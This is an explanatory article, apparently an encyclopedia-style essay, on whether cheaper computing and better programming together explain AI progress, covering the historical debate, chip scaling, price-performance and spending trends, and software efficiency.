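# Moore's law and programming skill as joint causes of AI progress

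## The claim and the terms it uses

Over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), computing became much cheaper and people became better at programming. A common explanation of AI progress credits both changes. The hardware improvement is usually called Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, with a doubling every year, and revised it to every two years in 1975. Programming skill has no comparable law or agreed unit of measurement, which is a large part of why the explanation is hard to test.

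The explanation turns up most often in accounts of the 1990s. In that decade AI programs began to do useful work in speech recognition, logistics and banking, and in May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Historians of the field tend to put these successes down to patient engineering and far faster machines, and to deny that any new paradigm lay behind them. The gain in speed was certainly enormous. The Ferranti Mark 1, on which programmers in Manchester wrote game-playing programs in 1951, managed something like 800 operations a second. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors managed about 11 billion, before counting its special chess chips. That is nearly 24 doublings in 46 years, or one every two years, the tempo of Moore's law. (The comparison ignores what each machine cost, so it is only loosely a comparison of prices.)

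Published versions of the explanation differ in how much credit they give to hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *ROBOT* (1998), credited the rise of chess machines to factors such as the treatment of endings and the scoring of positions, "and especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the move sequences that machines could explore. The philosopher Jack Copeland judged that progress in machine chess since Alan Turing's day owed much more to hardware engineering than to advances in AI. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), explained the improvement in computer chess by "the brute force expansion of computer hardware" alone. Moravec's version is the closest to the two-factor claim, though his ten-millionfold increase is not due to hardware alone, because more efficient code also lets a machine explore more sequences.

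### Three premises and two readings

Spelled out, the claim has three premises:

1. A dollar buys more calculation each year.
2. Programs get more out of each calculation.
3. These two trends together account for the gains in what AI systems can do.

The claim is difficult mainly because "account for" is ambiguous. On a weak reading, both trends were necessary, so the gains would not have come if prices had stopped falling or programmers had stopped improving. On a strong reading, the two trends are enough to explain the gains on their own.

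One can easily accept the weak reading and reject the strong one, because progress may have other causes. A company that spends a hundred times more on computers gets a hundred times more calculation even if prices don't change, so spending can explain some of the progress that the claim attributes to Moore's law. Data may be another cause. Kasparov told the BBC in 2017, in remarks that Slashdot's *Garry Kasparov* reprinted, that chess fell to brute force once "hardware got fast enough and databases got big enough and algorithms got smart enough". The strong reading has no definite meaning until someone defines whether a bigger database counts as better programming or as a separate cause.

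Deep Blue is a poor example of progress due almost entirely to hardware. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and IBM doubled the machine's speed before the rematch. *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) calculates how much further ahead the doubling should have let it search. A chess program looks ahead in plies, a ply being one move by one side. If it considers *b* continuations at each ply, looking *d* plies ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions, so doubling its speed adds log 2 / log *b* plies. For Deep Blue, *b* averaged four or five, which makes the gain a bit less than half a ply. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched remarked on a change in the quality of its play, and Simon and Seirawan concluded that most of the improvement came from added chess knowledge.

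This does not contradict Moravec, who was writing about several decades, while Simon and Seirawan were writing about a single year. The conclusion rests on a calculation about search depth and the impressions of strong players, not on a measurement. A proper test would run the 1997 chess knowledge on the 1996 hardware and count the wins. Researchers have since run tests of that kind on other chess programs.

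### The older dispute

People argued about the two factors long before Deep Blue. Alan Turing (1950) wrote that getting a machine to play the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, was a problem "mainly one of programming". He also expected to need better engineering, and guessed that the game would take at most 10^9 binary digits of storage, when 10^7 was practicable at the time. But he thought machines probably didn't need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

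The programming looked much harder. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. Their total output would be about 10^9 digits, the same as his storage estimate. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. So even in 1950, "programming" did not have to mean writing out every instruction.

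Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took much the same view in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, their plan for the workshop that founded the field. They granted that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines.

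Moravec (1976) opposed this view in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, arguing that machines were too weak by a factor of about a million and that the shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. He estimated that a brain has some 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing about a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion binary changes a second. A PDP-10, the standard computer of an AI laboratory, managed perhaps ten million by the same measure. He reached a similar figure from human vision, which he calculated does the work of about 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut that to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer could skip some of the work.

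Turing and Moravec both compared computers with nerve cells but reached opposite conclusions because they counted different things. Turing compared one component with one neuron and found the component a thousand times faster. Moravec compared the whole machine with the whole brain. The PDP-10 did one thing at a time while 40 billion neurons worked at once, so a thousandfold advantage per component did not make up the difference. Moravec's method was better for comparing total throughput. But his critics denied that a machine needs the brain's throughput to be intelligent, and his comparison does not show that it does.

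Moravec's remedy was to wait for cheaper electronics and build big machines out of them. He found that the price per electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by about 1986. He supported this with the history of flight, writing that "With enough power anything will fly." Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled because it lacked power, and engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had planes that flew, however badly.

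John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, answered him within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw "no guarantee" that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He thought the computers of 1976, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also denied Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

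McCarthy also argued that if computing power were all that was missing, a slow machine would still give the right answer, only later. By Moravec's own figures, a full analysis of one large picture would take a PDP-10 about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and the newer KL-10 about nine hours. Someone could therefore start the program and wait for the result. If no program gives the right answer at any speed, the problem is in the program.

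The argument is good, but Moravec's essay contains a partial reply to it. Researchers find the right program by trying many wrong ones, and they cannot try many when each picture takes two days. Moravec thought that faster machines would let people compare schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest better schemes. If he was right, cheaper computing is one of the causes of better programming. The two contributions would then not be fully separate, because some of what looks like programming skill would be an indirect effect of better hardware.

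By 1976, computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet by Moravec's own account the results were "embarrassingly sparse". He inferred that computers were still far less powerful than the problem required. Someone on McCarthy's side could as easily infer that twenty years of hardware growth had achieved little because the ideas were missing, and the record up to then was consistent with both explanations.

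Neither man gave up his view, but they disagreed less than it seems. McCarthy had granted in his 1976 reply that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, and he had also qualified his own view with a "perhaps" about vision. Much later, in *Basic Questions*, he still held that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, "if only we knew how" to program them. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) found that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and he now expected cheap machines to have brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that the argument that hardware was sufficient and only concepts were missing "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes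 of raw data every second.

McCarthy seems to have agreed with Moravec about why Deep Blue won. Moshe Vardi, then editor of Communications of the ACM, recalled that McCarthy was disappointed because the machine won through computing power, without a human expert's understanding of the game. For McCarthy, that made the victory a poor example of AI progress. So part of the disagreement was about what should count as progress. The claim about cheap computers and good programmers is about what systems can do, so beating Kasparov counts as progress regardless of how the machine did it.

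The claim needs two changes in light of this dispute. If McCarthy was right that old computers would have been enough, then cheap hardware was never necessary, and the weak reading is false. It is safer to say that both trends were necessary for the gains to arrive *when they did*. The claim should also specify whether "programming skill" includes the new ideas McCarthy thought were missing. If it does, his view fits within the claim, as a bet that programming matters more than hardware. If the term covers only careful engineering within known methods, then new ideas are a third cause, and one important new idea is enough to make the strong reading false.

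### The terms

The gains to be explained now extend far beyond chess. By late 2026, large language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next) hold conversations, carry out long software projects and prove theorems that mathematicians had not proved. A single game rating cannot measure all of this, so researchers have developed terms for measuring what goes into these systems and what comes out.

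*Compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Its unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, so a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, delivers 10^21 FLOP. This count doesn't measure how well a program uses the hardware. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), recent chips had gained more from extra cores, the separate processors on one chip, than from raw speed, and chess programs gained only about 60 to 65 percent from each doubling of cores. Dividing a problem among many processors is a programming problem, so even basic hardware figures depend a little on software.

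During *training*, a computer shows a model examples and adjusts the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, so that its answers improve. *Running* the model means using those numbers to answer a new question. Developers train a model once but run it every time someone asks it something. Chess engines of Deep Blue's generation used nearly all their compute for running. A language model needs a great deal for both, which complicates any statement about how much compute "went into" a result.

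One measure of output is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics problems scored by the share that a model solves. Benchmarks are easy to understand, but once models solve nearly every task, the score stops rising even if the models keep improving. Researchers therefore also track a model's *error*, or *loss*. For a language model, this is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a word is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of one quarter, 0.69 if one half, and zero if the model was certain of it.

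A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the compute, data and model size used in training. A simple version with compute alone is

*L* = *E* + *k* · *C*^(−*a*)

where *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Suppose that *a* is 0.05. Then ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the error by about 11 percent, and another ten times shrinks what remains by 11 percent again. What matters is the ratio by which compute grows, and the same absolute addition buys less and less.

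People compare the two factors by their logarithms because the gains from cheaper hardware and better programs multiply. A program that gets ten times more out of each operation, on a machine that does a hundred times more operations, is worth a thousandfold increase in compute. Dividing the credit by subtraction gives a split that depends on which factor comes first. If hardware comes first, it takes the total from 1 to 100, a gain of 99, and software then takes it from 100 to 1,000, a gain of 900, so software looks about nine times as important. If software comes first, it adds 9 and hardware adds 990, so hardware looks more important. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the order doesn't matter. In powers of ten, hardware contributes 2 and software contributes 1, for a total of 3.

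Chess ratings suit this treatment because equal multiples of computing speed give roughly equal steps in rating. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. *The New Chess World Champion* puts the value of a doubling in speed at 50 Elo points by an older estimate and nearer 30 by a newer one. According to a post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. One would expect a straight line if skill follows the logarithm of the inputs, but the line doesn't show whether hardware or software contributed more, because both were growing exponentially at the same time.

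Adding logarithms assumes that a better program gives the same proportional gain on a small machine as on a large one, an assumption that is easy to overlook in the chess example. If a method gives a tenfold saving on a large machine and none on a small one, the order matters again, because the new method gets no credit until the large machine arrives.

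## How computing became cheaper and how training runs grew

Hardware progress is easier to measure than programming skill, but Moore's law covers only part of it. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) examined how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package, making each component cheaper. But larger circuits also have more defects, and beyond some point the cost of rejected chips exceeds the savings. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for another ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on only five data points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964.

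Moore predicted the number of components on the most economical chip. He also expected a component in 1970 to cost a tenth as much as in 1965. But the cost of a calculation also depends on how many components it uses, how fast they switch and what the manufacturer charges for the chip. Moore gave no rates of change for these, and said only that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

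Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into its causes. By the annual doubling law, the number of components on the most complex chips should have grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", because engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolating and connecting the components. On a logarithmic scale, cleverness accounted for about 42 percent of the growth, more than either of the other two causes. Moore thought it could supply at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, when cleverness would be nearly exhausted, and this forecast is the source of the familiar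 two-year figure.

Even the slower pace took more and more people to sustain. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law thus describes what a growing number of engineers achieved, and it would presumably have failed long ago without them. Both factors in the two-factor claim therefore depend on human skill, that of the people who make chips and that of the people who program them.

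### Why smaller transistors were faster, and why that ended

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained how to do this without overheating the chip. If an engineer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by some factor κ, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts, the electric fields inside stay the same and the current falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² of the power. It also takes up 1/κ² of the area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. The smaller transistor also switches on and off κ times faster.

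Their worked example had κ = 5. A chip of the same size could hold 25 times as many transistors, each switching five times as fast, which gave 125 times as much switching with no extra heat. They built transistors at both scales, and the measured curves of current against voltage nearly coincided once they rescaled the axes by five. Programmers benefited because old programs ran faster on new chips without any changes.

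A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, is lowered. How steeply it rises depends on temperature and not on size, so it did not scale as transistors shrank. Dennard and his co-authors noted in 1974 that this was a particular concern for memory chips, and it later became a problem for all chips. According to Rambus, a chip-technology company, designers eventually could not lower the threshold or the operating voltage any further.

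The energy of one switching operation is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules that energy falls by a factor of κ³, but with the voltage stuck it falls only by a factor of κ. Since κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gives off κ times as much heat at the same clock speed, and κ² times as much if the clock speeds up as before.

Designers ran into this in the mid-2000s. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, date the marked slowing of Dennard scaling to 2007 and its practical end to 2012. In their chart of how fast general-purpose processors ran a standard set of programs, performance grew fastest from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, at 52 percent a year. After manufacturers turned to chips with several cores, it grew by 23 percent a year, then by 12 percent, and in the last few years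 of the chart by about 3 percent, which is a doubling every twenty years. Moore's law held up better, although by 2018 transistor counts were about 15-fold short of Moore's 1975 forecast, or some eight years behind it.

If AI had depended on ordinary processors, hardware would have almost stopped contributing to its progress around the time neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, began to succeed.

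### Parallel chips, special circuits and shorter numbers

AI avoided most of the slowdown because its calculations are unusually easy to divide up. Extra cores speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which involves huge numbers of independent multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first made for drawing images in games, can do thousands of these at once.

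To save energy, designers then built circuits specifically for matrix multiplication. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), reports that fetching an instruction and its data takes about 20 times as much energy as performing a single multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does so much arithmetic at once that this overhead drops to 22 percent. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in service since 2015, could do 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson report that it ran Google's neural networks 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor, using less than half the power.

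Manufacturers also designed chips to work with shorter numbers. Scientific programs usually store a number in 64 or 32 bits, but a neural network tolerates more rounding and often works with 16, 8 or even 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do in a second. It's hard to say whether this gain belongs to hardware or to programming, because the chip has to support the short format and someone has to find a way to run or train the model without the rounding errors doing harm.

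Nvidia presents the combined result as a successor to Moore's law, named Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company's own account, by Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, puts the gain at 1,000-fold in a decade for a single chip running AI models, and credits the move to smaller transistors with only 2.5-fold of it. Dally's later version is 5,000-fold in the twelve years to 2024. His factors multiply to 4,800, and taking logarithms turns them into shares:

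| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | 30% |
| Finer manufacturing | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

Finer manufacturing, the factor closest to Moore's law, accounts for about an eighth of the gain. This probably understates its importance, because without smaller transistors a chip could not fit so many matrix circuits. Critics of Huang's law have similarly argued that the gains depend on Moore's law rather than replace it.

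The headline thousandfold gain is a poor measure of progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines the version that Huang presented in 2024, which compares 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in 2016 with 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers in 2024. The later figure also assumes that half of the numbers are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for the zeros reduces the gain to about 130-fold. The 2024 product is also two chips joined together, each as large as the factory can print, so the gain per chip is about 65-fold.

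Del Sozzo and his colleagues fitted a trend to 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and found that speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62 percent a year, or 73 percent counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Huang's law implies 138 percent a year. They also doubt that the law can be extrapolated, and they are surely right, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

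### What a dollar buys

A faster chip makes calculation cheaper only if its price rises more slowly than its speed. The important quantity for the claim about AI is therefore *price-performance*, the amount of calculation that a dollar of hardware buys. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by about 15 percent a year, but that 16-bit calculation per dollar still grew by 41 percent a year. That growth is equivalent to doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

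The most recent estimate is a little higher. As of November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, shows performance per dollar growing 49 percent a year since 2023, or doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so switching to a shorter number format doesn't by itself count as a gain. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which includes the pace of Moore's law.

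Twelve quarters are not many, and the growth came in spurts. Price-performance rose at only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The long run looks steadier. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and delivers some 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Spread over nine years, that is also 49 percent a year. (The cost of retraining an old language model such as GPT-2, from 2019, has fallen much faster, but that fall includes better programs.)

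These prices depend on profit margins and export controls as well as engineering. Google pays roughly the production cost for the chips it designs, and in Epoch AI's data its v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 does at Nvidia's selling price. Part of Nvidia's price is profit margin, so stronger competition could make computing cheaper even without better chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, offers only about a third as much performance per dollar as the ordinary H100.

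A more serious problem is that all these figures measure arithmetic at its theoretical peak speed. A chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory, and memory has improved much more slowly. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, Del Sozzo's team found that memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a dollar's worth of hardware can fetch data, grew by 5.6 percent a year. Tasks limited by memory bandwidth have therefore become cheaper far more slowly than these figures suggest. Memory has also become a larger share of the component costs of AI chips, rising from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

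Measures of peak arithmetic can also understate growth in useful capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity behind it grew only 2.6-fold. So a figure like 49 percent, though a fair summary of the price of arithmetic, is a rough guide to the price of completing a task.

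### How much of the growth was spending

The amount of calculation in the largest training runs has grown far faster than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, those among the most capable at their date, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If a run uses five times as much calculation and costs 3.5 times as much, each dollar must be buying 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much calculation. Thus

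5 ≈ 3.5 × 1.43

and, on a logarithmic scale,

log 3.5 / log 5 ≈ 0.78 and log 1.43 / log 5 ≈ 0.22.

Higher spending accounted for about 78 percent of the growth and cheaper calculation for about 22 percent. Over six years, these rates multiply compute by about 15,600, through an 1,800-fold increase in spending and an 8.5-fold fall in price. The annual price factor of 1.43 is calculated by dividing compute growth by spending growth, so errors in either number affect it. It is close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, using largely different data.

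Spending's 78 percent share of the growth in training compute is uncertain, but the other estimates also put it above half. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Together, these rates would make spending's share about 59 percent, though this is a rough check because the two trends cover different periods and models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, shows the record cost of a run rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly twofold a year. If that is right, and price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, then compute grew about threefold a year and spending supplied 63 percent of the growth.

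Epoch AI has also split the growth by physical cause. It found that in models released since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a run 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth, and the rest came from using more chips for longer. Even that quarter required more spending, because the faster chips cost more.

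### Whether "Moore's law" is the right name

Moore's law matches the pace at which calculation became cheaper, but it is much weaker as an explanation. Doubling every two years is a 1.41-fold increase a year, and the estimates for the yearly gain in calculation per dollar are 1.41-, 1.43- and 1.49-fold. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because finer manufacturing now delivers only a modest part of the gain in chip speed, and most of it comes from specialized circuits and lower-precision numbers. The name suits the 1990s better, when shrinking transistors both put more of them on a chip and made chips faster. For language models, "cheaper calculation" is more accurate, and it leaves spending as a separate cause. The strong version of the claim, that cheap hardware and good programming are enough to explain the gains, therefore fails for language models.

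A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that companies spent so much only because decades of falling prices had made calculation cheap enough to be worth buying. At the P100's price-performance, a training run that costs $100 million on GB300s would cost $3.7 billion, and probably no one would have paid that for an unproven method.

The reply is right about the level of prices, but it does not explain the timing. Prices fell at least as fast in Moravec's day without any comparable rush to buy. Epoch AI's sales data provide a sharper test, though not a clean one, because the chips were used for running models as well as training them. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold, from about $3.8 billion to $27 billion, while price-performance hardly changed. Epoch AI connects the surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.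 Falling prices had made the spending possible, but the obvious explanation for the surge is that buyers had seen what the models could do. Better programs helped make the models useful, so programming deserves some of the credit for the spending.

### Limits on further growth

Most of the growth came from longer runs and more chips, and neither can keep multiplying for long. Run length will reach its limit first. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027. After that, developers can sustain the fivefold growth only by using more and faster chips.

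The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. If longer training accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the runs' yearly growth, the hardware in use at any moment must account for the remaining factor of 3.6. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs must be taking up a growing share of the world's supply, which can't continue indefinitely, especially when the same companies need chips to serve their customers.

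Fattorini's team put electricity at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, so even a doubling of its price would matter little. Getting enough power in one place is the difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the energy efficiency of the hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. Together, these let the largest site do about 3.2 times as many operations per second each year. That is slightly less than the 3.6-fold growth the trend requires, though developers could make up the difference by spreading a run over several sites.

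A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so the sites for the largest training runs of late 2028 need to be under construction by the end of 2026. As of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. These schedules depend on the grid connection being ready on time and on local residents not blocking or delaying the project.

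Whether financing will limit the growth is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and less than $1 billion a year to operate, so companies have to find nearly all the money before the site earns anything. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Yet Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

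The cost of training may keep growing 3.5-fold a year for a year or two, but three years of such growth would make it 43 times as large, and few budgets could cover that. If spending on training stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as calculation became cheaper, doubling about every two years instead of every five months.

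## What counts as better programming

Programming, the other factor in the claim, covers several skills that improve AI systems in different ways. A mathematician may find a method that needs fewer steps, an engineer may use more of a chip's capacity, and a research team may choose better text for a model to learn from. All of these raise software efficiency, the capability that a system gets from a given amount of compute. But some of these improvements have a firm limit, and it is debatable whether others count as programming.

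### Fewer operations or faster ones

A better algorithm reaches the same answer in fewer operations. One example is the maximum-flow problem, which asks how much can pass through a network of pipes of limited capacity. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reports that better algorithms have cut the time needed to solve it nearly as much as faster hardware has. A better implementation performs the same operations but wastes less of the machine's time.

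To show what implementation can be worth, Leiserson and his co-authors took a single matrix multiplication on one machine and sped it up step by step. Leiserson had already taught the exercise at MIT, and Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, explains why each step helps. The two matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each, and multiplying them in the textbook way takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives the times for the complete lecture version, which come down to this:

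| Program | Seconds | Speedup from the step |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested loops in Python | 21,042 | |
| The same loops in C | 1,156 | 18× |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× |
| Compiler's optimizations switched on | 55 | 3.3× |
| Work divided among 18 cores | 3.0 | 18× |
| Better use of fast memory and of special instructions | 0.39 | 8× |

Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement on every pass through a loop, while a C compiler translates the program into machine instructions beforehand. The order of the loops matters because computers fetch memory in contiguous blocks. In the original order, the innermost loop ran down a column of the second matrix, whose entries lie 4,096 places apart, so nearly all of each block went unused. In the better order, it runs along a row, whose entries are next to each other in memory.

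Part of the last gain comes from working on square blocks. Computing one row of the result, which has 4,096 numbers, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which also has 4,096 numbers, takes about 528,000, or 32 times fewer, because the program reuses each number many times while it is still in the processor's fast memory. The special instructions then operate on several numbers at once.

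The whole sequence makes the program about 53,000 times faster. The version published in 2020 has slightly different steps and a slightly larger total. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, gives that version's speedups as 47-fold for the move from Python to C and 62,806-fold overall.

None of these steps changed the number of operations. The Python program used less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's peak speed, and the final one used about 42 percent. Further tuning can therefore gain at most a factor of 2.4, and any larger gain requires a better algorithm. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that multiplies matrices in two-by-two blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4,096-row matrix can be halved twelve times, so his method needs at best (7/8)^12, or about a fifth, of the multiplications, though it requires more additions. Later algorithms have added little of practical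 use, and Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) described the gains of recent decades as fairly modest.

The 53,000-fold speedup is measured against a program that nobody would use for serious work, so it doesn't show that skilled programmers can make AI 53,000 times cheaper. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a rerun of the test by developers of a faster version of Python, found that calling NumPy, a standard library of compiled routines, was already about 3,000 times faster than plain Python. A beginner who knows the library's name can get that speedup with one line of code. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Leiserson works, also cautions that most applications won't see a speedup as large as 53,000-fold.

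The 18-fold gain from using all the cores is hard to credit to programming alone, because it also required a machine with 18 cores. The earlier programs used only one of them, and on a single-core machine the same programming skill would have produced no gain.

### Wirth's law

Most software has gone in the opposite direction. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People call this Wirth's law, though he credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser. In one of his examples, which the podcast *Episode 56* recounts, a text editor took up about 8 kilobytes in the 1970s, and one with the same capabilities took up 800 in the 1990s.

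The law is a complaint rather than a measurement, and taken literally it exaggerates, because it implies that every program runs slower each year, but the waste is real. Emery Berger, writing for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, points out that a Python integer occupies 24 bytes where 4 would do, and that the most popular languages date from years when performance seemed likely to improve forever. By 2008 processors had improved by 40 to 50 percent a year for three decades, and Larus (2008) asked in *Spending Moore's Dividend* where the improvement of several thousandfold had gone.

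Leiserson offers a kinder explanation for slow programs. He calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for other things they want, such as software that is safer, easier to change or quicker to write. On this view, a slow program is often a sensible choice. If an hour of a programmer's time costs more than the machine time it would save in a year, tuning the code wastes money.

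The premise that programs get more out of each calculation is false for much ordinary software. It is more likely to be true in AI, because efficient code saves more money there. Training a large model means repeating a few operations for months on very expensive machines, and making a $100 million run 10 percent cheaper saves $10 million, enough to pay a team of engineers for some time. Because of Wirth's law, researchers have to measure progress in AI software in AI systems rather than infer it from a general improvement in programming.

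### Better designs and better budgets

Researchers can also change what a network computes so that it learns more from each operation. One example is the *mixture of experts*, which divides part of a network into sections and uses only a few of them for each word. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that this improves efficiency by a factor of two, or perhaps three with later refinements. Another example is a better *optimizer*, the rule for adjusting the model's numbers after each batch of examples.

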